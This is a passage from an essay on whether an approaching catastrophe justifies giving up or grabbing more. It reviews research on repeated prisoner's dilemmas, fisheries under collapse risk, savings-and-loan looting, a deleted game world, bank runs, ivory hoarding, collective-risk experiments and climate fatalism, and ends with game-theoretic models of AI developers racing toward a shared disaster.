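| 2 | 100% |

A can do better still by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. So in a long game with a known end, it is often rational for a selfish player to cooperate for most of the game and defect at the end.

That is roughly what people learn to do. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results on whether experience makes people defect sooner or later. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five of them and ran a new one. Participants in the new experiment played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds each, with a new partner for each game. Some faced a strong temptation to defect and others a milder one.

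In the eight-round game with the milder temptation, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent while last-round cooperation fell. At the start, many participants switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Later, most settled on cooperating up to some chosen round, as long as their partner did, and defecting from then on. Among pairs who cooperated past the first round, the most common point for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. The earlier studies disagreed because people were learning both to cooperate at the beginning and to defect at the end, and the average cooperation rate depended on which they learned faster.

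In the four-round game with the stronger temptation, first-round cooperation soon fell to about 20 percent. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating took about as much trust in the eight-round game with the stronger temptation as in the four-round game with the milder one. First-round cooperation was similar in these two games, mostly between 40 and 60 percent. If people cooperated in long games only because they couldn't reason back through so many rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game.

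Thirty games may not be enough to show where this leads. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant's choices and simulated a thousand games. Cooperation fell below 10 percent quite quickly in three of their four versions, but declined very slowly in the eight-round game with the milder temptation. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) tested the long run directly, with 94 people who played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Defection began gradually earlier in the games for about a week, and then its timing settled. Roughly 40 percent of the players almost never defected first, although they earned less than the others from the second day onward. The rest mostly cooperated until one of the last four rounds. Waiting earned them more because they had a good chance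 of meeting someone who would cooperate to the end.

These players don't seem to have been badly wrong about each other. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people to predict their partners' moves. The predictions were generally accurate, and people expected play to develop differently when the game had a known end. A person who defects near the end may well be right that his partner was about to do the same. But if he is wrong, he gains 2 points and his partner loses 3. The approaching end makes defecting rational for a selfish player, but defecting can still harm his partner, so step 3 of the "might as well" argument still fails.

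### A resource that may collapse

Competition between fishing crews makes it hard to isolate the effect of an approaching end. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, consider a single manager who controls the whole fishery and wants to earn as much as possible over time. He discounts later earnings at an interest rate of r. The fishery may suddenly change for the worse, with a hazard rate of λ.

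To this manager, a fish left in the sea is an investment. Let G(s) be the yearly growth of a stock of size s. Its slope, G′(s), is the extra yearly growth from leaving one more unit of fish in the water. If that extra growth is above the interest rate, r, he should leave the fish there, and if it is below, he should catch it, sell it and bank the money. With no threat of collapse, the best stock size is the one at which G′(s) = r.

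Now suppose the collapse would wipe out the whole stock, at a random time that fishing does nothing to affect. Each fish he leaves may be gone before he can catch it, so it has to earn more to be worth leaving. The rule becomes

G′(s) = r + λ

The danger acts exactly like a higher interest rate. For a worked example, measure the stock so that it would reach 1 if nobody fished, and let growth be s(1 − s). The slope is then 1 − 2s, so the best stock is (1 − r − λ) / 2. With r = 0.05:

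| Hazard rate (per year) | Average time to collapse | Best stock | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.475 | 0.249 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 years | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 years | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 years | 0 | 0 |

If the hazard rises from zero to 0.45, the manager should immediately catch nearly half the fish he would otherwise have kept. He should still leave a quarter of the original population in the water, even though he expects to lose it in a little over two years, because the fish breed fast enough to be worth the risk. Catching all the fish makes sense only when the hazard reaches 0.95.

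So the risk that a resource will soon be gone can be a sound reason to take more of it without being a sound reason to take it all. How much more depends on how quickly the resource grows. If the stock grew a tenth as fast, the manager would maximise his profits by stripping it once the hazard reached only 0.05, with the collapse still twenty years away on average. This puts slow-breeding animals and old forests at risk, and a poacher reasons the same way when he hunts a rare species harder because he expects it to die out.

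But this is only one of four cases that Polasky and colleagues analyse. The collapse may destroy the stock or only make the fish breed more slowly, and fishing may have no effect on the risk of collapse or may raise it by thinning out the stock.

| | Fishing doesn't affect the risk | Fishing raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The change destroys the stock | Catch more | Could go either way |
| The change slows the stock's growth | No difference | Catch less |

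If the change only slows growth and fishing has no effect on the risk, the manager should carry on as though there were no threat. He loses nothing by waiting, because the fish he leaves in the water will still be there after the change, and he can then catch and sell the surplus at the same price.

If fishing does make the slowdown more likely, he should fish less than he would without the threat, because a larger stock helps preserve the good conditions.

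The remaining case is a collapse that destroys the stock and that fishing makes more likely. The manager has a reason to catch more, since he may lose whatever he leaves, and a reason to catch less, since leaving more makes the loss less likely. Suppose the hazard in the example is 0.3 × (1 − s), so that it is 0.3 for an almost empty sea and zero for a full one. The best stock is then about 0.64, well above the 0.475 he would keep with no threat, and the hazard at that stock is about 0.11. If the hazard were fixed at 0.11 whatever he did, the best stock would be only 0.42, so the same level of danger would be a reason to fish more rather than less.

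If the hazard were large and fishing barely affected it, the best choice would shift back towards catching more. Nkuiya and Diekert (2023), in *Stochastic growth and regime shift risk in renewable resource management*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which the stock also varies randomly from year to year. An outside threat favours heavier fishing, while a threat that responds strongly enough to fishing favours caution. A fisherman who considers only the probability of collapse, and not the marginal effect of fishing on it, can't tell which situation he is in.

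The results are limited by Polasky and colleagues' assumptions that the price of fish stays the same however many the manager catches, and that he cares only about revenue. Nkuiya and Diekert cite later work in which, without such simple assumptions, a threat of slower growth can also justify heavier fishing. They also describe a model with several users, who take what they can when the collapse looks hard to avoid and cooperate more when they think caution could prevent it.

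Still, the clear result in favour of taking more requires both the fixed hazard and the total loss. These conditions fit a fishery that an undersea volcano might destroy, but not one endangered by overfishing, where people are more likely to say that they might as well keep fishing.

### Looting a firm that others will have to rescue

Unlike the fishery manager, who bears the whole loss if the stock collapses, the owner of a company can often walk away from its debts because his liability is limited. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) examines what happens when an owner can take money out of a firm and leave the losses to someone else. Its main example is the 1980s crisis among American savings and loans, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent the money mostly for housing. The government insured the deposits, so savers had little reason to care whether a thrift was sound.

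If a firm is worth more to its owner when run well than the most he can take out of it now, he does best to run it properly. If he can take out more than the firm is worth, he does best to take the money and let the firm fail, which Akerlof and Romer call looting.

Suppose a thrift has assets worth $100 million and owes its depositors $95 million. It is solvent, and V is $5 million. But the accounting rules let the owner report profits that don't exist, and he can use them to pay himself $8 million. If he does, the thrift has $92 million left to cover $95 million of deposits, and the government pays the missing $3 million.

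The real damage is usually much greater. To report those profits, the owner may have to make loans that look lucrative this year but are certain to go bad. If the loans lose $20 million, the government has to cover $23 million. The owner has destroyed $20 million to gain $3 million. This is sensible from his point of view because he has already decided to let the thrift fail, so any extra future earnings would go to the creditors instead of him.

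The risk of prison or a lawsuit can change the owner's decision. If he would pay $4 million to avoid that risk, looting is worth only $4 million to him, and he will run the thrift honestly for $5 million. But looting is more attractive when a firm is already insolvent, because almost anything the owner can take out is more than the firm is worth.

One of the clearest cases Akerlof and Romer describe is Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas. Developers and thrift owners sold land back and forth among themselves at rising prices. A friendly appraiser then used those sales to value similar land, which allowed the thrift to lend developers more than the land was worth. The loans included enough money to pay their own interest for years, so the thrift reported high earnings, and the developers collected generous fees. Regulations limited how much a thrift could lend to any one borrower, so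 Empire kept needing new borrowers and eventually paid finder's fees to people who brought in a "developer" with a clean enough financial statement.

Akerlof and Romer point out that many thrifts didn't keep proper records of their loans or even make borrowers fill in an application. That makes little sense if the owners were gambling, which is how many economists had explained the thrift crisis. An owner whose firm is nearly bankrupt may take wild risks because he gains if they succeed and the government pays if they fail, much as a losing ice hockey coach pulls his goalkeeper. But such an owner still wants his loans to succeed, so he checks that his borrowers can repay.

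The share of the total damage that came from looting is harder to determine. Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8 percent of thrifts with shareholders failed, compared with 8.1 percent of thrifts owned by their depositors. Akerlof and Romer roughly estimate that the crisis would have cost about $60 billion rather than $140 billion if every thrift had behaved like the depositor-owned ones, but the difference includes losses from gambling as well as looting.

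The owner in the example started with a solvent thrift and would have had $5 million if he had run it properly. His situation was therefore not lost from the start, although a looter may sound like someone making the "might as well" argument, especially once the firm is past saving. Looting is rational for him because other people bear the loss, which is also the most obvious reason to think it wrong.

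An AI executive who expects everyone to die resembles a looter in that nearly all of the loss would fall on other people, though he would die too.

### The last days of a game world

An online game that its owners are about to delete may be the closest we can get to an experiment on how people behave when the world is about to end. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) uses records of 81,174 players and about 275 million actions from a test version of ArcheAge, a fantasy game in which thousands of people fight monsters, build houses and trade with each other. The test began in December 2011 and ran for about eleven weeks, after which the company deleted every character and everything the players had made or earned.

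The title of their paper refers to a saying often credited to Martin Luther, that he would plant an apple tree even if he knew the world would end tomorrow. But near the end, players sharply cut back on completing quests, raising their characters' levels and changing their abilities. They had mostly done these things for a later reward, which was no longer going to come.

Most of them didn't turn on each other, though. The game let players kill characters of their own race but treated it as murder and penalised it. Such killings became more common, relative to permitted fighting, over roughly the last third of the test. But only 334 players committed any in the last two weeks, or 0.4 percent of everyone who took part, though some of the others had already left. Players who stayed to the end sent and received more mail on their last day and formed more groups, and the mood in public chat stayed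 steady or became slightly happier. Spending in the final week was, if anything, slightly lower, although Kang and colleagues had also expected people to spend their savings before they lost them.

Kang and colleagues then compared players who stayed to the end with players who had quit earlier. Killing was among the actions most likely to jump on a quitter's last day, but it ranked 48th among those who stayed. Both groups could ignore the penalties, because neither would be playing tomorrow. One possible explanation for the difference is that the game would continue without the quitters, so they, like the looters, were escaping consequences that their victims still had to live with. Kang and colleagues suggest another, that quitters had lost their attachment to the game while people who stayed to the end were loyal to it. The records don't show which is right, because players chose for themselves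 whether to leave.

The study shows that people can stop investing in the future without starting to prey on each other, but it is much weaker evidence about a real catastrophe. Nobody died, and players went back to their ordinary lives afterwards. Many probably expected to play again when the company ran another test or released the finished game, and some may have known what to expect from one of the three earlier tests. Some people also enjoy killing other players' characters as part of the game, so even the 334 may not have thought they were doing anything wrong.

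The study also differs in a more basic way from the cases that matter most here, because the company was going to delete the game world whatever the players did. A player who stopped improving his character did nothing to bring the end closer. The study can't show how the same people would have behaved if the world would have survived once enough of them gave up something profitable.

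## How the belief that all is lost can cause the loss

Some losses depend on what people believe, although no belief of the ArcheAge players could have saved their world from deletion. A sound bank can fail because its depositors expect it to, and traders who expect a species to die out can cause its extinction. In such cases, premise 1 of the "might as well" argument, that the bad outcome will occur whatever I do, can be true for everyone involved, but only because enough of them believe it.

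### A run on a sound bank

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983. A bank promises depositors their money whenever they ask for it, but lends most of it out for years. If too many people ask at once, the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry and at a loss.

In a simplified version, ten people deposit £100 each, and the bank invests the £1,000 in a project that will be worth £1,300 in a year. If the bank sells any part of the project early, it gets back only 60p for each pound invested. One depositor is deciding whether to withdraw his £100 now or wait for his share of the project.

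| | The others wait | The others withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| He waits | £130 | £0 |
| He withdraws | £100 | £60 |

If all ten depositors withdraw, the bank can raise only £600, so each gets £60. If one depositor waits while the other nine withdraw, they take the whole £600 and he gets nothing. Each depositor therefore does best by doing what the others do. Like the stag hunt, the game has two equilibria, one in which everyone waits and one in which everyone withdraws. If a depositor expects the others to act together, he should wait only if he thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that they will wait.

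During a run on a sound bank, a depositor's money is lost because the other depositors are withdrawing theirs. If the project the bank invested in had been worthless from the start, everyone's money would have been lost even without a run. A depositor in the queue may not be able to tell which is the case. Since the bank ends up bankrupt either way, people who predicted its failure will feel vindicated even if their prediction caused it.

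Governments prevent most runs by insuring deposits. If the government guarantees a depositor his £100, he gets at least that much by waiting and no more than that by withdrawing, so he has no reason to run. If all ten depositors reason this way, the guarantee costs the government nothing. But deposit insurance also made it easier for the owners of American thrifts to loot them.

### How the same herd can survive or die out

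In *Elephants*, Kremer and Morcom (1996) found that expectations can similarly determine whether a species survives. Africa's elephant population fell from about 1.2 million in 1981 to just over 600,000 in 1989. The inflation-adjusted price of uncarved tusks rose from $7 a pound in 1969 to $66 in 1989, and dealers in Hong Kong stockpiled large amounts of ivory.

The stockpiles are important because ivory can be stored for years, unlike fresh fish, whose price depends only on today's supply and demand. If dealers expect ivory to be scarce in ten years, they buy it now to sell later, which raises today's price. The higher price attracts more poachers, who kill more elephants, and ivory becomes scarce, as the dealers expected.

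The animals also have to be available to anyone who can catch them. An oil field owner who expects higher prices will leave his oil in the ground, but a poacher who spares an elephant just leaves it for the next poacher.

Kremer and Morcom illustrate this with an example that lasts two years. Poachers kill some animals, the survivors breed, and the poachers return. The example assumes that consumers use the product up, so it fits rhino horn, which people take as medicine, better than ivory. Let X be the size of the herd at the start, c the cost of killing an animal, r the interest rate and D(p) the number of animals that buyers want at a price of p. Poachers may kill the whole herd in the first year if

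X < D(c) + D((1 + r)c)

The right-hand side is what buyers would want over the two years if the price just covered the cost of killing an animal and, in the second year, the interest on storing its horn. If the herd is smaller than that, the whole herd's horn will sell for more than it cost to obtain.

Let B(x) be the number of births in a herd of x. The animals may survive if

X − D(c) + B(X − D(c)) > D(c)

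This means that after one year's ordinary poaching and breeding, there are more than enough animals for a second year's.

Both conditions can hold for the same herd. Suppose a herd has 90 rhinos, each rhino costs $10,000 to kill, and the interest rate is 10 percent. At a price of $10,000 per rhino, buyers want the horn of 50 rhinos a year, and they want 5 fewer for every $1,000 added to the price. The rhinos that survive the first year increase in number by half.

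| | Traders expect survival | Traders expect extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Price in year one | $10,000 | $10,476 |
| Rhinos killed in year one | 50 | 90 |
| Rhinos born | 20 | 0 |
| Price in year two | $10,000 | $11,524 |
| Rhinos killed in year two | 50 | 0 |
| Rhinos left | 10 | 0 |

If traders expect the price to stay at $10,000, they don't store any horn, because they would lose $1,000 in interest on the horn of each rhino. If they expect extinction, they store the horn of about 42 rhinos for the second year, when the price will be 10 percent higher, enough to cover the interest. Their buying pushes this year's price above the cost of killing a rhino, so poachers kill every rhino. The rhinos, poachers and final customers are the same in both columns.

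With fewer than 84 rhinos the herd would die out in any case, and with 95 or more it would survive. Between those numbers, its survival depends on what traders expect. A higher interest rate makes hoarding less attractive, and at 40 percent the herd of 90 would be safe. Kremer and Morcom point out that a government can also deter hoarding by prosecuting people who store the product.

For a poacher in the right-hand column, the first premise of the "might as well" argument can be true. Someone else will kill any rhino he spares, so his q is practically zero. But the herd is doomed only because traders expect it to be.

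Traders don't have to be certain of extinction to bring it about. Kremer and Morcom also analyse a model with no final year, in which traders believe there is a constant chance of a sudden switch to extinction. If they think the chance is small, they store nothing and the herd is unaffected. If they think it is larger, they build up stocks. If they think it is above a certain level, the herd can't survive until the switch.

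How quickly the fear grows also matters. A herd may survive several small increases in fear but not a single jump of the same total size, because a jump would make traders try to build up their stocks all at once. Kremer and Morcom tentatively suggest that officials should regularly publish news about a herd, instead of covering up a decline and hoping the herd recovers before anyone finds out.

### Changing what traders expect

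A government might save the herd by promising to protect it at almost any cost if it falls below a certain size. With such a promise, Kremer says in Virginia Postrel's column *how not to treat elephants like fish*, "you don't get into this bad, self-fulfilling trap". Traders who believed the promise would stop expecting extinction and have no reason to hoard, so the government might never have to spend the money.

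If traders don't believe the promise, the government can build up a stockpile and threaten to sell it when the herd gets too small. In the rhino example, the horn of six animals would be enough. If poachers killed all 90 rhinos, traders would have the horn of 96 to sell over two years, and the first year's price would fall to about $9,900, less than it costs to kill a rhino. Kremer and Morcom think this threat is easier to believe than a promise of unlimited spending, since a government has no reason to hold on to its stockpile once the species is dying out. The published version, *Elephants* (Morcom and Kremer 2000), concludes that the promise may be the cheapest remedy for a government with credibility, and the stockpile for one without it.

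Bulte, Horan and Shogren (2003), in *Elephants*, a comment on that article, object that a government with a warehouse full of ivory may have a reason not to sell it. Extinction would make the ivory more valuable, and they find conditions in which African governments that want revenue would prefer extinction. They had already argued in *Banking On Extinction* (2001) that international conservation organisations should hold the stockpiles instead. Kremer and Morcom replied that their proposal was meant to prevent extinction. That was its aim, but a government could still build the stockpile and then refuse to sell. The remedy works only if something makes the government sell, and traders know that.

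Private dealers have the same incentive. Kremer and Morcom mention that poachers in Zimbabwe killed rhinos even after game officials had removed their horns. One wildlife official said they did this because news of the species' disappearance would raise the value of stockpiles abroad, though the poachers may just have wanted the stumps that were left. Mason, Bulte and Horan (2012) describe large speculative stocks of tiger bones, bear bladders and rhino horn in *Banking on extinction*. They conclude that betting on the black rhino's extinction is probably profitable if the speculators can collude. Speculators who collude to bring about extinction can't claim that it would have happened whatever they did.

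De Alessi (2004), in *An Ivory-Tower Take on the Ivory Trade*, argues more broadly that the model is too far from real conservation to guide policy. He thinks the best hope for elephants is private ownership, which would make them worth protecting. Kremer (2004), in *Response to De Alessi*, restates the difference between goods that people can store and goods they can't. De Alessi (2004), in *Reply to Kremer*, accepts that some of this is reasonable but says it doesn't answer his main criticism.

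De Alessi is right that the theory doesn't show that the real elephant population was ever at a size where expectations decide whether it survives. But Kremer and Morcom did consider private ownership in their 1996 version. They thought it would work for only a fraction of elephants, because elephants roam over huge areas and break through ordinary fences. They also admit that their case for stockpiles doesn't strictly apply to a good that lasts forever, because buyers would store whatever the government sold. Ivory is nearly such a good, although it wears out and carved pieces go out of fashion.

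Ivory prices fell after governments banned the trade and cracked down on poachers. Kremer and Morcom think this fits their model, in which better protection means more ivory in the long run and therefore a lower price today. But a ban also deters buyers, which could have lowered the price even if traders' expectations had not changed.

### Experiments with a shared target

It is hard to tell whether expectations caused a real collapse, since nobody can rerun the events with more hopeful people. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment that simulated a disaster in the laboratory. Six students received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they would probably lose it.

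Only half of the groups reached the target when missing it meant a 90 percent chance of losing everything. Groups did even worse when the chance was 50 or 10 percent, but that is weaker evidence of despair, because success was clearly worth what it cost only at the highest risk. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody in the group paid anything, each player would keep an average of €4 at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent.

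In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) ran a version with 312 participants in Bonn, mostly students. Each participant started with 40 tokens worth €0.25 apiece. If a group of six missed its target of 120 tokens, its members lost 90 percent of what they had left. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw everyone's contributions after each round.

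In this game, what a player should do depends on what he expects from the other five. If they give 100 tokens between them, he can complete the target with 20 and keep 20. If they give 84, he has to pay 36 and keeps 4, which is what he would have kept by giving nothing and letting the group fail. Below 84, he does better to give nothing. (This ignores the real carbon permits that Luo and colleagues bought with the money in the fund, which some players may have cared about.)

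The target can also become impossible to reach even if everyone gives the maximum. Six players can give at most 24 tokens a round, so a group that needs 80 tokens with three rounds left has already failed, and its members should keep their money. A group that needs 60 could still succeed if nearly everyone gave the maximum. But a player who doubts that the others will give enough may stop contributing, and if enough players do the same, the group will fail.

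Luo and colleagues gave players in some groups a 20 percent chance of losing all their remaining tokens even if they met the target. Economic theory predicts that people who dislike risk will then contribute less. But 15 of 17 groups met the target with this added risk, the same as without it. A third condition increased players' savings by a quarter to compensate for the risk, and 17 of 18 groups succeeded.

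That is the right response for a player who cares only about his average winnings. The extra danger reduces the value of every outcome by a fifth, so the best choice stays the same. A chance of losing everything for unrelated reasons doesn't justify giving up on reducing the danger he can do something about.

The two groups that failed without the extra danger had each collected at least 116 of the 120 tokens, so their members must have kept contributing until nearly the end. With the extra danger, one group collected only 68, and the only group that failed in the compensated condition collected 92. These two look more like groups that gave up, but two groups are too few to show that the extra danger was the cause.

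*Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (2024) describes two much longer experiments, in which groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. Each player received 100 points a day, and the group needed to contribute 300, an average of 50 each. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024) reports that players gave almost 51 points on average when failure carried a 90 percent risk of losing the day's earnings, but just over 48, slightly less than the required average, when the risk was 60 percent.

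Communication can help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups of 3, 7 or 11 people played a game much like Milinski's, and some of them could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This very limited communication was enough to reverse the inaction.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

People can also fail as a group without first persuading themselves that they will. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before choosing, each player proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge of an amount.

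Eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and all ten did when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. In another 20 groups, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after everyone had paid. All 20 of these groups failed to avoid the loss. Their members had pledged slightly more than members of the groups that knew the threshold, but the groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, compared with more than 150.

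The reason is that one more chip can be worth much less to its buyer when the threshold is uncertain. If a group knows that it needs 150 chips and has 149, the last one costs its buyer €1 and saves him €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary payment, so he loses €0.80 on every €1 chip. But each chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so all the players would be better off if everyone bought more.

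The uncertainty therefore turned a game like the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Even a player sure that the others would buy plenty of chips would have done better not to buy the expensive ones. Assuring the players that the others would cooperate would have solved the problem only in the groups that knew the threshold.

A little uncertainty may not matter. In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups could still cooperate when the range of possible thresholds was narrow, and that their behaviour changed sharply around the width at which theory predicted cooperation would fail. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), a review of this research, adds that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain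 than when there is no threshold at all.

### Fatalism about climate change

Many people think the climate is past saving. When Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, 56 percent agreed that humanity is doomed. It is less clear whether such beliefs make people do less about climate change.

Some surveys suggest that believing the climate is lost can make people less willing to protect it. In *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), Mayer and Smith found that people in many countries who thought climate change was beyond human control were less willing to change their behaviour or pay to prevent it. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), Marlon and colleagues separated two kinds of pessimism among Americans. People who thought humans can't affect the climate were less likely to support climate policies, but people who doubted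 that others would do enough were, if anything, more likely to support them. Roughly, then, support was lower among people who thought the climate was lost whatever anyone did, but not among those who thought it was lost because of what others would do.

Surveys like these can't show which came first. Someone who doesn't want to give up flying may find it convenient to believe that nothing can be done, just as players in the token experiment who could take more were more likely to believe the worst of their partners.

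Experiments avoid that problem, and their results are more mixed. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) had people read optimistic or pessimistic accounts of progress in cutting emissions. The optimistic account made readers more hopeful but less worried, and weakened their motivation to act. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of these, a gloomy account of the effects of climate change, made people about 12 percent more willing to share climate information. None of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several got them to do less.

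These experiments mostly changed how bad people thought the situation was, not whether they thought anyone could still improve it. In the terms used earlier, bad news about emissions raises p, the probability of disaster, but an argument for giving up depends on a low q. People who hear that a danger is large may work harder if they think their work will help. So the experiments count against the common assumption that frightening people about the climate makes them give up, though they don't rule out a harmful effect of fatalism.

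Even if it is too late to prevent climate change, people can still limit it. Warming of 2°C would do less damage than warming of 3°C.

### Whether the stance contradicts itself

Suppose a bank with ten depositors faces a run. Each can correctly conclude from what the other nine are doing that the bank will fail whatever he does. Together they are also right that it will fail, but only because they all believe it. Each depositor's reasoning is still coherent, even though the failure depends on beliefs like his, because he can't stop it alone.

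But he can't change the other nine people's minds by changing his own. If he recovers his confidence while they are in the queue, he loses his last £60 and the bank still fails. His belief that the bank will fail is true and well supported. The same goes for one poacher among thousands, so the stance is coherent for both.

A depositor who can't save the bank alone is mistaken if he concludes that the ten depositors can't save it together, because they still could by waiting. If he understands this, he has a reason to want the others to stop running, even while he is running himself. He can join the queue and call for the government to guarantee deposits without contradicting himself. It would be inconsistent, though, to oppose the guarantee on the grounds that nothing could save the bank.

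One person's change of mind can also sometimes affect the outcome. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the two groups that knew the threshold and still failed each had a single player who gave far less than he or she had pledged. In Luo and colleagues' game, a player who keeps contributing after a bad round shows the other five that the target may still be within reach. A famous investor who announces that a bank is finished may start a run on it.

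Step 3 of the argument, that continuing adds a benefit and no harm, may fail even when one person can't affect the outcome. If the tenth depositor waited, the other nine would share the £600 and get about £67 each. When he joins the queue, they get £60 each, so the £60 he rescues comes entirely from their shares. This harms them, but few people would blame him, because he has as much right to the money as they do. A dealer who hoards rhino horn because he expects the species to die out has no comparable claim on the rhinos.

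## Why AI developers may race towards a disaster they all share

A depositor who joins a run on his bank at least gets some of his money out, but an AI that nobody can control would be as bad for the company that built it as for its rivals. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the prospect of this disaster doesn't make developers more cautious, however bad they think it would be, because a developer who lets someone else go first suffers it too.

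### How the size of the disaster drops out

Tan's model has two developers, and the game ends when one of them deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. Five quantities matter:

- V, the value of the prize if the AI is safe
- π, the chance that it is safe
- D, what a catastrophe would cost each developer
- c, the cost of deploying
- f, the share of the prize that goes to the loser

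The developer who deploys first, the leader, can expect

(1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − c

and the other, the follower, can expect

fπV − (1 − π)D

The follower has deployed nothing, but a catastrophe costs him just as much as it costs the leader. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − 2f)πV − c. D has gone. A developer who has to be either leader or follower therefore prefers to lead whenever

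V > c / ((1 − 2f)π)

however terrible the catastrophe would be. Whether deploying is worth the risk at all is a separate matter. Compared with getting nothing and losing nothing, the leader comes out ahead only if

V > (c + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − f)π)

and this threshold does rise with D. Suppose that deploying costs 10, the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each developer | A developer deploys to beat its rival above a prize of | Deploying is worth the risk to that developer above | Deploying is worth the risk to the two together above |
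|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 2,020 |

The last column counts the catastrophe twice, once for each developer. It leaves out everyone else in the world, so the true figure would be far higher.

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", and it gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse. If the prize is 60 and the catastrophe is a loss of 100, deploying first is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30, and letting the rival deploy is worth −50. The developer expects to lose either way, but to lose less by deploying.

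The probability of a catastrophe still has some effect on the developer's decision, even though its size has none. If the AI had a 10 percent chance of being safe, the developer would need a prize of 100 to go first, because it wins nothing if the AI is unsafe.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first usually survives, so the prospect of retaliation gives it good reason to wait, but in the AI race he describes, waiting protects nobody. He also expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race unless governments respond by changing what the developers stand to gain or lose.

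One such change is a penalty that only the leader pays, so it wouldn't cancel out. A penalty of 200 for an unsafe deployment would raise the first threshold in the example from 20 to 220. Tan concedes that nobody could put up a deposit worth twice the damage of a global catastrophe, though a smaller one would still help. Guaranteeing the loser about 45 percent of the prize would also raise the threshold to 220, since there would be much less to gain by going first.

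### The same race as a stag hunt

A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, starts from similar assumptions and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. Winning with an AI under control is worth W, and losing to a rival that controls its AI is worth −W. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. The winner loses control with probability p, in which case each side gets −D. If both pause, each gets 0.

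| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |

If the rival builds, the doom term −pD is there whether one builds or pauses. It cancels, and building is better by (1 − p)W, just as in Tan's model. If the rival pauses, the term appears only once, because there is no doom if nobody builds. Pausing is then better when

p > W / (W + D)

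Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of doom is below 10 percent, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 percent, it is a stag hunt, in which each side would pause if it were sure that the other would.

The two analyses therefore agree about what a selfish developer should do if his rival will build anyway, but disagree about whether he may assume that the rival will. Tan compares only leading and following, which leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If we add that outcome to his example with a value of 0, and suppose that two developers who both try to deploy are equally likely to be first, then a catastrophe valued at −100 produces four situations.

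| Prize | What kind of game it is |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | Neither developer wants to deploy |
| 20 to 120 | Stag hunt |
| 120 to 220 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 220 | Both do better by racing than by both holding back |

The whole suicide region is a stag hunt. A worse catastrophe deters a developer more, unless he is practically certain that his rival will deploy. With a prize of 60 and a loss of 100 from catastrophe, he does better to hold back if he thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that his rival will hold back too. If the loss is 1,000, a 2 percent chance is enough.

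### Whether the rival is bound to build

Tan thinks the race is already under way and treats a rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice". He contrasts this with a model from the research organisation RAND, in which the players choose before the race starts and restraint can be stable. But whether a rival could still stop depends on facts about the rival that can't be derived from the algebra.

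AI companies are building as fast as they can, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race without being in a situation that rewards racing. She imagines several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing its neighbours pull theirs in is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse. The distinction matters because a rival who has misjudged his own interests might stop building if he learns of his mistake, while one who has a dominant reason to build will continue whatever he learns.

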